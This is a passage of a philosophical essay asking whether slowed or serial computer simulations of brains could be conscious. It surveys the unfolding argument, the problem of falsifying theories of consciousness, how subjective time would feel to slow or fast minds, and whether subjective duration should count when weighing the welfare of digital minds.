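One can care about hardware without accepting IIT. The philosopher Derek Shiller, who is sympathetic to functionalism, points out that functionalists need one theory of which organization consciousness requires and another of what it takes for a physical system to have that organization. Without limits on what counts as a part, almost anything could have the organization of a brain, as the cases of the rock and the dust showed. Shiller therefore suggests that the parts must have a certain integrity, which might take the form of continuity over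 time. A neuron remains much the same object from one moment to the next, but a computer assigns memory as it needs it, so the memory cells that store a simulated neuron's voltage now may store something else a moment later.

Shiller illustrates the worry with a "brain transducer", a machine that takes in a frozen brain, dismantles it, and builds a new frozen brain from different atoms, in the state the old one would have reached next. It then does the same to the new brain. The series of brains goes through the right states, and each state determines the next, but Shiller thinks we should take seriously the possibility that the series has no unified experience, or no experience at all.

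Even the simple serial method described earlier can lack continuity in this sense. If its two lists swap roles, each neuron moves to a different memory cell each round. A programmer could fix this by copying the results back into the original cells. So Shiller's condition doesn't rule out serial processing as such, though many ordinary computers would fail it because they also move data between several kinds of memory.

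Brains replace their own material too, and it matters whether the replacement is measured against clock time or against the brain's signaling. If a protein lasts about a week, a neuron keeps nearly all its proteins during a second of experience. If someone slowed a brain's signals so that a second's worth of signaling took a century, but let the proteins turn over at their usual rate, the brain would replace them about 5,000 times over that century. Slowing every process equally would avoid this, because the turnover would slow down as well.

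The philosopher Wanja Wiese reached a firmer conclusion about conventional computers in 2024. He grants that the right neural computation may be sufficient for consciousness but asks whether a machine has to carry it out in the right way. Karl Friston's free energy principle describes mathematically how self-organizing systems, such as living things, maintain themselves. Wiese uses it to argue that these systems share a kind of causal flow that conventional computers lack. A conventional computer fetches data from memory, changes them in the processor and sends them back, so two memory cells that represent connected neurons never act on each other directly. Wiese thinks this difference could separate a system that replicates consciousness from one that only simulates it.

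A faster processor wouldn't remove the detour, so Wiese's argument counts against a serial computer at every value of k. A machine that gave each simulated neuron its own processor and memory might meet his requirement, even if it ran a thousand times too slowly. But neurons don't act on one another directly either, since their signals have to cross synapses. The difference must be that each synapse serves one connection, whereas the processor serves them all in turn. Over a complete round of updates, though, each cell's new value depends on the others as it should. Wiese therefore needs a reason to judge the computer by what happens *within* a round. IIT's rule about grain would be one, but anyone who adopts it may also have to accept IIT's implication that grids can be conscious.

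Kanai and Ma try to state what a simulation would have to share with a brain to have the same experience. In earlier work, they had treated two internal states x and y as the same functional state if they would lead to the same outputs whatever happened next. If δ*(x, w) is the state that x leads to after a series of inputs w, and o gives the output, the condition is

o(δ*(x, w)) = o(δ*(y, w)) for every w.

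Comparing systems by their outputs alone doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation of their states, but it ignores how they produce those outputs. An enormous table of answers would count as equivalent to a brain, and so would an "unfolded" network that does the brain's work without any loops. Kanai and Ma therefore also consider the system's internal mechanisms, asking how each relevant change to an internal part would affect the other parts and the final output.

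A simulation must carry out the computation through real divisions in the hardware. Its internal parts must respond to interference as the brain's parts would, and it must preserve the relevant boundary between the agent, its body and the world. Kanai and Ma conclude that if consciousness depends only on this structure, any system that meets these conditions has the same conscious properties, whether or not people call it a simulation.

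A serial machine easily meets some of these conditions. If it stores a neuron's voltage as a number across 32 memory cells, that number affects what the processor does next. How a serial machine responds to interference depends on the timing. If someone changes x between rounds in the serial swapping machine, y will be different at the end of the next round, as in the parallel machine. But if someone changes x after the machine has copied it into the spare cell, y is unaffected, and the machine soon overwrites the change. In the parallel machine, changing x at any point before the tick affects y. Kanai and Ma leave the choice of which kinds of interference are relevant to theories of consciousness, so their conditions alone don't determine whether the serial machine passes.

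The boundary is harder to find in a serial computer. The same processor updates the simulated person's neurons, her hands and the chair she is sitting on, so nothing in the processor separates her from her world. The memory does contain a boundary of sorts, because changes to the chair can affect her neurons only through her simulated senses. Whether that boundary counts depends, again, on whether the relevant structure can consist of relations that hold from one round of updates to the next.

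Kanai and Ma say that anyone who denies that a simulation is conscious must identify the structure it lacks. Tononi and Wiese both point to the wiring. Slowness would be an odd candidate, because their conditions, like Chalmers's, specify which state must come next but not when.

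## Why these requirements are hard to test

Asking a simulated person what she experiences would not reveal whether experience depends on when a system's states occur or only on their order. She would give the same answers at any speed, and on a serial or a parallel machine.

### Why the answers don't change

Let s(n) be the simulated person's complete state after n steps, u(n) the input she receives at that point, and r(n) whatever she says or does. Her program amounts to two rules:

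s(n+1) = F(s(n), u(n)) and r(n) = G(s(n)).

Suppose a fast parallel machine and a slow serial one start in the same state and receive the same inputs. If they are in the same state after n steps, the first rule puts them in the same state after n + 1. So they agree at every step, and by the second rule they give the same reports. (For the serial machine, a step is a full round of updates. If the program uses random numbers, both machines need the same ones.) If each step covers Δ seconds of simulated time, step n happens at clock time

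t(n) = k × n × Δ.

The slowdown factor k appears nowhere else. To keep the inputs the same, the experimenters only have to deliver each one at the right t(n).

Both machines produce the same sequence of reports, so a test that uses only the content of reports gives the same verdict on both. If experience disappears somewhere between k = 1 and k = 1,000, that verdict is wrong for one of the two speeds.

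Suppose a neurologist shows a simulated patient a red card and asks what colour she sees. At k = 1,000, a question that normally takes two seconds takes 33 minutes to deliver, and she eventually answers "bright red", as she would have at k = 1. If the neurologist speaks at the normal rate instead, the question lasts two thousandths of a second for her and she hears a click. Her reports then differ only because her ears received something different.

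The result is exact for two runs of the same program. It is only approximate for a simulation and the brain it copies, because small rounding errors grow, as they do in weather forecasts. After a while, the simulated person may say things the original didn't, though they could still be things the original might have said.

### Could the simulated person settle it by introspection?

Her memories and private judgements are part of s(n), so they don't change with k either. If an operator slowed a volunteer's simulated brain for an hour of simulated time and then restored its speed, she would remember an ordinary hour, whether or not she had experienced anything during it. General anaesthesia leaves a gap in memory because it changes what the brain does, but a uniform slowdown doesn't change that. A pause of 1,000 years in the middle of an experience, a case that Campero and colleagues take from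 Shiller, would leave no gap either, and she would finish the sentence she was saying as if nothing had happened.

Let J be her judgement that she is having an experience. If the slow run goes through the same states either way, then

P(J | she has experience) / P(J | she has none) = 1,

and J gives an onlooker no reason to favour either possibility.

She might object that her evidence is the experience itself, not her judgement about it, and that she couldn't have this evidence if she weren't conscious. Usher, Negro and colleagues (2023) defend a similar view of evidence in general in *When philosophical nuance matters*. They think awareness itself is the basic datum for a science of consciousness, and that reports matter only because we can infer awareness from them. If she is conscious and learns that her k is 1,000, she can correctly conclude that any minimum speed must be lower than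 hers. But if there is a minimum and she is below it, the same reasoning leads her to the same conclusion, which is then false. So introspection could give a slow person evidence against a minimum speed, but she couldn't pass that evidence on to anyone else. An ordinary person's introspection shows only that the normal pace is fast enough.

### Unrolling a network

A well-known argument against theories such as IIT also starts from identical reports. Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*, compare recurrent networks, which contain loops, with feedforward networks, in which signals only travel forwards. The two cells x and y from the earlier toy machine form a small recurrent network, because each affects the other. If the output is the value of x, Kanai and Ma show how to get the same output without a loop. Instead of reusing the two cells, one builds a new pair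 for every step:

x₁ = y₀, y₁ = x₀ ⊕ u₀

x₂ = y₁, y₂ = x₁ ⊕ u₁

x₃ = y₂, y₃ = x₂ ⊕ u₂

For a starting state of (1, 0) and inputs of 0, 1 and 1, the two networks behave as follows:

| Step | Recurrent network | Unrolled network | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | x = 1, y = 0 | x₀ = 1, y₀ = 0 | 1 |
| 1 | x = 0, y = 1 | x₁ = 0, y₁ = 1 | 0 |
| 2 | x = 1, y = 1 | x₂ = 1, y₂ = 1 | 1 |
| 3 | x = 1, y = 0 | x₃ = 1, y₃ = 0 | 1 |

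They also agree for every other starting state and set of three inputs. But the unrolled network needs eight cells instead of two, and no cell in it affects an earlier one. Its integrated information is therefore zero, so according to IIT it has no experience. According to Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory, people consciously see something when activity in later visual areas feeds back to earlier ones. If one takes this theory to be about physical wiring, it also implies that the unrolled network has no experience.

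Doerig and colleagues argue that such theories face a dilemma. Scientists have to rely on reports to find out who is conscious. They can't assume from the start that brain activity is a sign of consciousness, because that link is what they want to discover. Every recurrent brain has a possible feedforward counterpart that would give the same reports. If the counterpart is conscious, the theories are false, and if it isn't, no experiment could show this. Stimulating the brain with electrodes or magnetic pulses doesn't help, because Doerig and colleagues count the stimulation as another input, which the feedforward system could also receive.

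They also imagine surgeons replacing the part of someone's brain that processes sound with a feedforward implant that responds to incoming nerve signals with the same outgoing signals as the original tissue. The patient still says the drizzle of the rain is music to her ears. According to the theories, her hearing may no longer be conscious, but nothing she says or does could reveal this.

Nobody could unroll a whole brain in practice. With one cell per neuron and steps of a quarter of a millisecond, one second of activity would need about 340 trillion cells. Unrolling also works only for a fixed number of steps, but *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) mentions another method, Krohn–Rhodes decomposition, which breaks a machine into simpler ones that pass signals in one direction.

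Kent and Wittmann (2021), in *Time consciousness*, point out that unfolding a network adds layers in space, which changes how it produces an output but not when. Slowing a network uniformly changes only when it produces the output. The dilemma is therefore easier to construct for a minimum speed, since it needs only a slower clock. Usher and colleagues describe a later version of the argument, by Herzog, Schurger and Doerig, that involves serial processing. In this version, a serial computer simulates a person's brain and controls a robot, which passes every test of consciousness that the person passes.

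### Kleiner and Hoel's general result

Kleiner and Hoel (2021), in *Falsification and consciousness*, show that the problem isn't specific to loops. They divide the data o from an experiment into reports and internal measurements, such as brain scans. A theory uses the internal measurements to predict which experiences the system might be having, pred(o). Experimenters use the reports to infer which experience it is having, inf(o). There is a mismatch if

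inf(o) ∉ pred(o),

which means that the inferred experience isn't among the predicted ones.

Suppose the internal measurements could differ while the reports stayed the same. One could then replace the system with another that gives the same reports but for which the theory makes an incompatible prediction. Experimenters would infer the same experience from both systems, so at least one of the predictions wouldn't match that inference. Kleiner and Hoel conclude that either every inference from reports is wrong or the theory is already false. This holds for any theory that makes at least two incompatible predictions.

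For example, a theory that requires a minimum speed predicts that the neurologist's patient has an experience at k = 1 but not at k = 1,000. She says "bright red" in both cases, so the theory's defenders have to say that her second report is misleading. That position is consistent, but it means they can't use such reports to test the theory.

Kleiner and Hoel give the example of a "sufficiently fast" Turing machine that holds a conversation as well as a person. The machine needs to be fast only so that it can reply within the time a person will wait.

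Tying the theory to reports doesn't help. If people experience exactly what they can report, no data could make predictions and inferences disagree. Kleiner and Hoel prove that a theory of this kind is either already false or impossible to falsify.

Other sciences avoid the problem by independently measuring the two things they want to relate. To test the theory that a gas's temperature depends on the average energy of its molecules, physicists can measure the temperature with a thermometer and the energy by another method. But brain scans and reports both depend on the physical state of the brain, and no instrument responds to experience independently of that state.

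### Evidence from human brains

*On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) describes the dispute over unfolding as unresolved. Usher and colleagues reply that if identical reports made theories about wiring unscientific, they would also make theories about algorithms unscientific, including the functionalist theories that Doerig and colleagues want to keep. Reports don't reveal a system's algorithm any more than its wiring. For instance, a program that starts by adding 7 to a number and subtracting it again uses a different algorithm from one that skips those steps, but gives the same results. Yet cognitive scientists do learn about algorithms by combining several kinds of evidence.

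They also think that scientists can use evidence about brains without circular reasoning. Researchers could use magnetic pulses to disrupt feedback in part of the visual cortex, ideally their own, and notice whether their experience changed. This would test whether human consciousness needs feedback without assuming the answer. A theory that passed many such tests could then settle cases that reports can't. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* takes this approach, arguing that if evidence from human brains validates IIT, we can infer that typical computers aren't suited to consciousness, however much they behave like us.

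Testing these requirements in anything other than humans is harder. Kleiner and Hoel object that if only human reports count, an octopus's behaviour is no evidence of whether it is in pain. Usher and colleagues say we can either extend theories by analogy or, for now, make no claims about minds unlike ours. They mention Block's view that for a robot that works like us but has different physical parts, we don't even know what would count as evidence for or against its consciousness.

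Human brains all run at roughly the same speed, so evidence from them can't show whether a time limit on conscious processing is a set length of time or depends on how fast the brain runs. It also can't show whether consciousness requires parallel processing. Every human brain processes information in parallel, so a theory that includes this requirement fits the human evidence exactly as well as one that leaves it out.

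Doerig and colleagues add that brains may have loops simply because loops save space and energy. Brains also have to work in parallel to act in time, as Dennett argues, so we would expect conscious brains to be parallel even if consciousness didn't require it.

Infants provide a little variation in how fast brains process what they see. When adults consciously see a picture, their brains produce a late electrical response that starts after about 300 milliseconds. In 2013, Sid Kouider and colleagues showed babies faces for varying fractions of a second and found a similar response, but it started after about 750 milliseconds in one-year-olds and 900 in five-month-olds. If this response is a sign of conscious vision in babies too, conscious vision can take three times as long as in adults. But babies can't confirm that they saw the faces, and anyone who thinks conscious processing has to be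 fast can deny that such a late response is a sign of consciousness.

### Experiments that change the brain's timing

We could test this more directly by altering the timing in a volunteer's brain and asking what changes. If her reports stay the same, we learn no more than we do from the slow simulation. If they change, her brain's computation has changed too, so we can't tell whether the timing affected her experience directly or only by changing the computation. Cooling a brain has this problem because it slows some processes more than others.

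*Changing rhythms.* Two quick beeps can make a single flash look like two. In 2015, Roberto Cecere, Geraint Rees and Vincenzo Romei reported that people with a slower alpha rhythm (around 10 cycles per second) see this illusion even when the gap between the beeps is longer. When they applied weak currents to the scalp at a slightly lower or higher frequency, the range of gaps that produced the illusion widened or narrowed. In 2022, Steffen Buergers and Uta Noppeney looked for a link between alpha frequency and such effects and found little evidence of one. Even if the link is real, the currents target one rhythm and not the whole brain. Slowing a rhythm from 10 cycles per second to 8 lengthens each cycle from 100 to 125 milliseconds. A signal that still takes 10 milliseconds to cross the brain then arrives after 8 per cent of a cycle instead of 10 per cent, which could change how the receiving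 neurons respond. The result might show that the brain uses this rhythm to combine sights and sounds, but it would not show that experience requires a certain number of cycles per second.

*Adding delays.* No existing device can delay all the signals between two brain regions, but a dark lens can delay the signals from an eye. If you cover one eye with a dark lens and watch a pendulum swing from side to side, it seems to move in an ellipse, towards you and away again. The darker image takes a few milliseconds longer to process, and the brain treats the mismatch between the eyes as a difference in depth. If you cover both eyes with equally dark lenses, both signals are late, but the pendulum seems to swing in a straight line again. The path you see therefore depends on the relative delay between the eyes.

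An experiment that used a machine to lengthen the delay between the brain's hemispheres from 10 to 50 milliseconds would have the same problem. If the volunteer described two separate streams of experience, the cause might be that the hemispheres had stopped coordinating, as they do when surgeons cut the connection. The experimenters could rule this out by delaying everything else to match, but then her reports would go back to normal.

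Suppose a chip replaces some of the tissue in an otherwise normal brain. A slow chip would send its signals late, which would also change their timing relative to signals in the rest of the brain. A fast serial chip could send every signal on time, but then the rest of the brain would receive exactly what it did before, as with the feedforward hearing implant, and the patient would say the same things. If she said that her hearing had gone, this would show that the chip's signals didn't match those of the tissue it replaced.

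Some people hear through a device that works partly in series. In 1991, Blake Wilson and colleagues described a cochlear implant that sends pulses to its electrodes one at a time. Its users understood speech better than they had with an implant whose electrodes were all active at once. The components of a sound therefore don't have to reach the nerve simultaneously for someone to hear them together. But the implant replaces only part of the ear, and the auditory nerve and brain still work in parallel, so it doesn't show that a serial device could produce the experience of hearing.

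Kent and Wittmann propose a different kind of test, which is whether a theory of consciousness can explain how long a stimulus, the neural activity and the experience each last. They reason that neural activity takes time, even though neurons don't have to turn red to represent red. They also argue that the present moment we experience extends over seconds, while IIT and global workspace theory deal mostly with periods of a few hundred milliseconds. Such tests could favour one theory over another for human brains, but they couldn't reveal a minimum speed, because someone whose brain and display slowed down together would give the same reports about duration.

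### Simplicity and coincidence

If no experiment can decide between two theories, one might still be simpler. Suppose that in one theory experience depends only on causal organization, and in the other it depends on causal organization plus a minimum pace. Both fit the same reports, but the second contains an extra number that nobody can measure, and scientists usually leave such numbers out.

The second theory implies fewer minds, but that doesn't necessarily make it simpler, because simplicity in science usually concerns laws. Astronomers, for example, don't prefer a theory because it predicts fewer stars. Kleiner and Hoel remark that it may even be parsimonious to suppose that many physical systems are conscious.

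Usher and colleagues suggest that when a property accompanies consciousness in humans, the simplest assumption is that it does so elsewhere too. This rule is less helpful for serial machines than for slowed brains. A slowed brain differs from a normal brain only in pace. A serial computer shares the brain's computation but not its wiring, so the rule supports opposite conclusions depending on whether we start from the computation or the wiring. Larissa Albantakis, a proponent of IIT whom Usher and colleagues cite, starts from the wiring and finds little reason to think that a feedforward robot would be conscious.

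The coincidence argument starts from the question of why an unconscious simulation would talk about experience at all. Earlier steps in the simulated patient's program cause her to say that the red is bright. If she has no experience, her program alone explains everything she says. But the same computation takes place in an ordinary person's brain and seems to explain that person's words equally well. If experience is something beyond the computation, it makes no difference to what the person says about it, and the person is right only by luck.

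Doerig and colleagues describe how to build a network that reports seeing a cat while, according to IIT, it experiences the smell of ham. One could also build it to experience seeing a cat, but the match between report and experience would be "just a coincidence". In *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) conclude that if IIT were true, we couldn't trust anyone's reports of their own experience. Because IIT starts from such reports, they think accepting the theory undermines the reasons for it.

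The argument has less force against a simulation copied from a particular brain. If someone photocopies a letter that reads "I am writing this by hand", the copy contains a false statement, but there is no coincidence to explain, because the original was handwritten. In the same way, the simulation may talk about experience because it copies someone who had it. This reply wouldn't apply to simulated creatures that evolved without any human model and began to wonder about experience on their own.

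A defender of IIT can also deny that experience has no effect in an ordinary brain. Experience might cause reports in a brain while something else causes them in a computer, just as a spring can drive one clock and a battery another that shows the same time. The second clock's battery doesn't make the first clock's spring redundant. This answer is reasonable when the two systems have different parts or wiring.

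The answer is much weaker for a minimum speed. In a slowed brain, the same parts cause the same reports through the same steps, so nothing has replaced experience in causing them. An animal's survival also depends on keeping up with its world, not on exceeding a separate minimum speed for experience. It would be remarkable luck if our brains exceeded a minimum of half the normal human pace, but little luck would be needed to exceed a millionth of that pace, because any brain quick enough to dodge a predator would do so easily. The coincidence argument is therefore a good reason to doubt a minimum close to our own speed. It does much less to rule out a very low one, which could still exclude the machine that takes a century to simulate each second.

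## What a slowed or speeded mind would experience, and how much it would count

Since reports can't show whether a slow simulation is conscious, suppose that it is. We can then ask what a slow life would be like for the person living it. We can also ask how much her pains and pleasures would count compared with ours, since a headache that lasts an hour for her might last six weeks by the clock.

### Five minutes to see a flash

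If a brain takes 300 milliseconds to turn a flash of light into a conscious percept, a simulation with k = 1,000 takes five minutes of clock time. By Sejnowski's figure, someone working by hand at one operation per second needs about 32 million years for each simulated second, so they would need about 9.5 million years to simulate seeing the flash. Five simulated minutes, long enough to boil an egg, would take about 9.5 billion years, or about twice the age of the Earth.

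The flash and the egg need not feel slow to the simulated person. You can tell that something is slow only by comparing it with something else, such as your pulse, your thoughts or a clock, and in her world all of these have slowed by the same factor. Her heart beats about 350 times while the egg boils, so the wait can feel as long to her as it would to anyone else. She doesn't experience waiting for the worker to finish each operation, because a year of the worker's time advances her brain by only about 32 billionths of a second, which is too short for a neuron to do anything.

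Anyone who thinks that the simulation produces her experience should expect her experience to slow down with it. *The Subject in Subjective Time*, a draft paper based on a master's thesis in bioethics, shows what would follow if she were conscious but her experience kept pace with the clock outside. Suppose she talks to a friend for a minute of simulated time, which takes 1,000 minutes outside at k = 1,000. She would have experienced the whole conversation after one minute outside, when her simulated friend had barely opened his mouth.

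All this assumes that none of the four requirements for consciousness rules out her experience. At k = 1,000, a minimum processing rate would rule it out if that minimum is above a thousandth of a brain's normal pace. A requirement that her processing rate match her surroundings would rule it out only while she watches an ordinary room. If consciousness requires the hardware itself to have the right relative timing, or to have many parts working at once, a serial machine doesn't meet the requirement at any speed.

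### How long her present lasts

You can see the second hand of a clock move, but you can only infer that the hour hand has moved. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Consciousness*, the specious present is long enough to contain the change we experience directly. *Explanation in theories of the specious present* (Arstila, 2023) lists estimates of its length from a few hundred milliseconds to a few seconds, and William James thought it might cover as much as 12 seconds. At k = 1,000, a specious present of half a second takes more than eight minutes of clock time, and one of 12 seconds takes three hours and 20 minutes.

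These figures assume that the specious present stretches along with everything else. Its length, like the window in which neurons combine signals, presumably depends on the brain's own pace. If the specious present instead stayed at half a second of clock time, it would cover only half a millisecond of simulated time, too short to contain a note or a visible movement. The simulated person would then mistakenly say that she could see the second hand moving.

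Whether a slow machine can have a specious present also depends on how the length of an experience relates to the length of time it presents. On the view Arstila calls retentionalism, an experience happens in an instant or a brief moment but presents a longer stretch of time. Retentionalists can easily allow for slow minds, because they already think the two lengths can differ. Extensionalists think that an experience lasts as long as it seems to, so they have trouble allowing for a mind that takes eight minutes to experience a note that seems to last half a second.

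Extensionalists could reply that only the proportions have to match, so that a note that seems twice as long as another takes twice as long to experience. Uniform slowdown preserves those proportions. Extensionalists could instead insist on a match in clock seconds, but we don't experience durations in seconds. We learn that a note lasts half a second by comparing it with a clock, and the simulated person gets the same result with her simulated clock.

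Arstila doubts that the specious present explains how we experience change. He describes an alternative in which each experience covers only a moment, and hearing *do* leaves an unconscious effect that changes how we hear *re*. In a slowed brain the effect of *do* lasts longer by the clock, so it is still present when *re* arrives.

### Watching the world outside

A slow or fast mind would notice its speed if it could see our world. Tomasik (2011), in *Sentience and clock speed*, discusses an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. They imagine an upload, a simulation copied from someone's brain, that runs a thousand times faster than the original (k = 0.001) and watches the world through a camera. In the time a dropped coffee mug takes to fall, the upload finishes the morning newspaper and sends a few emails.

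For an upload running 1,000 times faster than a human brain, the 0.4 seconds or so that a mug takes to fall from a table would last almost seven minutes. If the upload asked its operator a question and the answer took two seconds, it would wait 33 minutes. A lamp that flickers 100 times a second, too fast for us to see, would brighten and dim once every ten seconds.

At k = 1,000, the same mug falls in less than half a thousandth of a second of simulated time. The simulated person sees it on the table and then in pieces on the floor. A day lasts 86 seconds. People cross the room too quickly to be seen, and someone who sits reading for an hour appears for less than four seconds. A lamp that blinks once every ten seconds looks steady, because it blinks 100 times per second of simulated time. If someone computed the simulation by hand for long enough, the simulated person could watch the Atlantic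 Ocean open in about six seconds.

She would also see things we can't. Lee (2013), in *Subjective Duration*, points out that time-lapse films let us perceive patterns that are normally invisible, such as plants shooting towards the sunlight. Bamboo that grows 90 centimetres in a day would seem to her to rise about a centimetre per second.

If a simulated person ran at normal speed yesterday and runs about a thousand times slower today, the world would seem to her to have sped up. If she had always run that slowly, a day that lasted 86 seconds for her would seem normal. Lee imagines two people, Quickly and Slowly, named for how fast the world looks to them. A one-second flash seems to Slowly the way a two-second flash seems to Quickly. Neither has to be mistaken, because each perceives events in the way that is normal for that person.

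### What makes an event feel long

Time can also seem to drag or fly without a change in the speed of the whole brain. Mogensen distinguishes felt duration from judged duration, which is just a belief about how much time has passed. Someone could be in pain for six minutes and believe it was five, without the pain having felt any shorter. Experiments give this distinction some support, since people's reports of how fast time is passing are unrelated to their estimates of how long a sound lasted, at least for sounds of up to half a minute. But the reports are unreliable. People may say an evening flew by only because they looked at a clock and found it was late.

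One theory explains how long an event feels by the speed of thought. Mogensen describes a student whose steering failed at 60 miles an hour. The car seemed to take five minutes to stop, although it took a few seconds. Valtteri Arstila and Ian Phillips have each proposed that a person's thoughts speed up in such emergencies, so events seem slow in comparison. Phillips seems to think people are directly aware of their faster thoughts, while Arstila thinks they notice how quickly they can shift their attention and react. Neither expects people to see more detail in rapid events, and an experiment found no sign that people in a frightening free fall did.

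The philosopher Carla Merino-Rajme (2015), in *Featured Philosop-her*, asks why three hours at a good party can feel very short even though each word your friends say seems to last as long as usual. She rejects two simple explanations: that you were unconscious for most of the party, and that you forgot more of it than you would have forgotten of a dull one.

Merino-Rajme suggests that experience comes in short, tightly unified chunks, such as hearing the "ding-dong" of a doorbell. The more of these chunks you notice during an event, the longer it feels. At a party you are too absorbed to notice many of them, whereas during a boring film your attention wanders and you notice more. This account works less well for music, since you can't listen to a tune without experiencing time. In *The Fragmentation of Felt Time*, she later proposed that absorbed attention breaks up felt time.

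Mogensen prefers a simpler version that counts all the chunks, or frames, whether or not anyone notices them. On this version, we may notice a change in the frame rate only because we start to see details that are usually a blur.

Suppose that a mind has n thoughts or frames per second of simulated time. During an event that lasts d seconds by the clock, it has

N = n × d / k.

A one-second event in our world therefore contains a thousand times as many thoughts or frames for the fast upload as for us. If the event is part of a simulated world, d is k times its simulated length, and k cancels out. The two theories therefore agree about minds that run uniformly faster or slower, and disagree only when part of a mind changes speed:

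| Change | If the speed of thought matters | If the number of frames matters |
|---|---|---|
| Whole mind runs twice as fast, world unchanged | World seems half as fast | World seems half as fast |
| Mind and world both run twice as fast | No change | No change |
| Only thoughts speed up | Events feel longer | No change |
| Only frames speed up | No change | Events feel longer |

*The Subject in Subjective Time* objects that extra frames would only sharpen experience, as a higher frame rate does for a film. If extra frames made a conversation feel twice as long while the brain processed it at the usual speed, the draft argues, a person's experience would run ahead of the conversation. But an event can feel longer without experience running ahead of it. For example, a dull film feels longer than an exciting one of the same length, and viewers still experience its ending when it happens.

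### Can information measure felt time?

A third idea is that a stretch of time feels longer the more information the brain processes in it. The University of Sussex's *What makes time fly?* describes a study in which people watched videos of a quiet office or a busy street and estimated how long each had lasted. People gave longer estimates when the videos produced more large changes in activity in the brain's visual areas, and the researchers could predict the estimates from that activity alone. But the estimates may reflect how long people judged the videos to be, rather than how long the videos felt. The idea also doesn't explain why time flies at a party, where plenty happens.

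Lee doubts that any measure of the information flowing through awareness can show how long an experience feels. Someone who puts on glasses takes in more visual information every second, but the seconds don't seem longer. On such a measure, a brain that did twice as much in parallel, at the same speed, would also experience two felt seconds in every second, as if it were running twice as fast.

Lee also rejects the idea of a "phenomenal metric", a built-in property of each stretch of experience that fixes how long it feels. If there were one, an illusion that stretched felt time should affect everything the person is experiencing at that moment. When an unusual sound interrupts a series of identical ones, it seems to last longer than it does, but it doesn't make a light flickering at the same time seem to flicker more slowly. Lee thinks this may count against a single metric. In his view,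 the closest thing to the felt length of an experience is how long it seems to have lasted when we look back on it.

### Flycatchers, flies and mice

If k is the only difference between two minds, we can compare their speeds step by step. We can't do this for a person and a fly, since neither is a copy of the other, so biologists have looked for indirect signs of speed. A light that flickers fast enough looks steady, and the frequency at which this happens is called the critical flicker-fusion frequency. Mogensen puts this at about 60 flickers per second for humans, 146 for a small bird called the pied flycatcher, and 200 to 350 for honeybees, dragonflies and flies.

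If the number of frames rises in proportion to these figures, a flycatcher has as many frames in one minute as we have in 2.4, and the insects have three to six times as many as we do. But flicker fusion depends partly on the eye and isn't a direct count of frames. If Drissi-Daoudi and colleagues are right that human perception combines information over windows of up to 450 milliseconds, we may have only two or three frames per second, even though we can see a light flicker 50 times per second.

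Other measures give different results. Tomasik quotes a theoretical estimate, based on how much glucose brains use, that neurons fire an average of 6.18 times per second in mice and 1.68 times in humans. By that measure, a mouse would live 3.7 times as fast as a person, but he doubts that average firing rates are a good guide to the speed of experience.

Flicker is even weaker evidence if felt duration depends on the speed of thought, because thoughts can speed up without making vision any sharper. It is also unclear how to compare amounts of thought in a person and a fly. Mogensen says this is like asking whether more charge has flowed through a wire than water through a pipe. So these figures are reasons to suspect that animals experience time differently, but they don't show by how much.

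### Subjective time as a measure of welfare

Speed raises a moral question when we decide whose pain to relieve first or how long to punish someone. Suppose a court sentences the fast upload to four years in prison. Four years of clock time would be 4,000 years for the upload, while four years of simulated time would pass in 35 hours of clock time. Bostrom and Yudkowsky formulate, without arguing for it, the principle that when the duration of an experience matters in itself, its subjective duration is what counts.

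Subjective time, as they use the term, depends on how fast a mind's basic computations run, not on how long the experience seems. A stimulant may make someone's thoughts race, but they think it probably doesn't speed up the brain's basic computations much, so the person lives through about as much subjective time as before. For a simulation, subjective time in this sense is close to simulated time. An argument against caring about *felt* duration may therefore not affect their principle.

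Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, apply the principle to future digital minds. They expect such minds to think at least thousands of times faster than humans, and perhaps millions of times. If a digital mind lives through thousands of subjective years in a calendar year, they think its gain from a longer life should be measured in subjective time. Fast minds could then be "super-beneficiaries", which get far more well-being than humans from the same resources.

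Running a mind faster takes more hardware. Doubling the speed initially costs about twice as much, but the cost rises more steeply near the limits of technology. Hardware that can run 1,000 minds at normal speed for a year could therefore run one mind a thousand times faster. Both options produce 1,000 years of subjective life, but in the second they all go to one person. Shulman and Bostrom say this is especially relevant to moral views that give priority to people who already exist, because an existing person can receive the extra years.

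*The Subject in Subjective Time* tries to show how strong the intuition behind the principle is with a thought experiment in which you wake up in an arcade and are told that your whole life so far was a game that lasted a few minutes. Most of us wouldn't accept that our joys and sufferings counted for only a few minutes' worth. But as the draft acknowledges, you would feel the same if the machine had just given you false memories of a long life. The reaction alone therefore can't show that a compressed life counts in full, and we need some other reason to treat it differently from a falsely remembered one.

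### Mogensen's case against felt duration

Mogensen denies that feeling longer makes a pain worse if its intensity and clock duration stay the same. Pain tends to make time drag, and pleasure tends to make it pass quickly. If felt duration counted, an hour of pain would therefore outweigh an hour of equally intense pleasure, as some philosophers believe it does. But Mogensen thinks felt duration looks unimportant on each of the two main theories of it.

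If felt duration depends on the speed of thought, a pain feels longer when your thoughts move faster relative to events around you. Mogensen can't see why that should make the pain worse. He accepts that racing thoughts can make a pain more intense, for example by making you imagine disasters, but then the harm comes from the intensity. *The Subject in Subjective Time* replies that we misjudge this case because we picture an ordinary mind with racing thoughts, not a whole mind running so fast that the world seems to move in slow motion. This reply has some force, because in a fast simulation the processing of the pain speeds up along with the thoughts, whereas in Mogensen's example only the thoughts speed up.

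Even if felt duration depends on frames, Mogensen argues that more frames of pain aren't obviously worse, because a mind with continuous experience seems possible. Such a mind would have no countable frames, infinitely many, or one for each unbroken period of consciousness. In the last case, counting frames would make eight hours of pain no worse for it than one second. So we can't assume that frames are the units of pain, and he considers two reasons why they might matter.

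More frames might reveal peaks of pain that fewer frames would average out. Suppose the badness of a moment of pain is the square of its intensity. Two moments with intensities of 2 and 8 then have a total badness of 4 + 64 = 68, but if the brain averages them into two moments of intensity 5, the total is only 25 + 25 = 50. But this gives no reason to think that a perfectly steady pain gets worse with more frames.

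Alternatively, there may be unnoticed gaps between frames, which shrink when the frame rate rises. If each frame lasts x milliseconds and each gap y, closing all the gaps multiplies the time spent in pain by

(x + y) / x = 1 + y/x.

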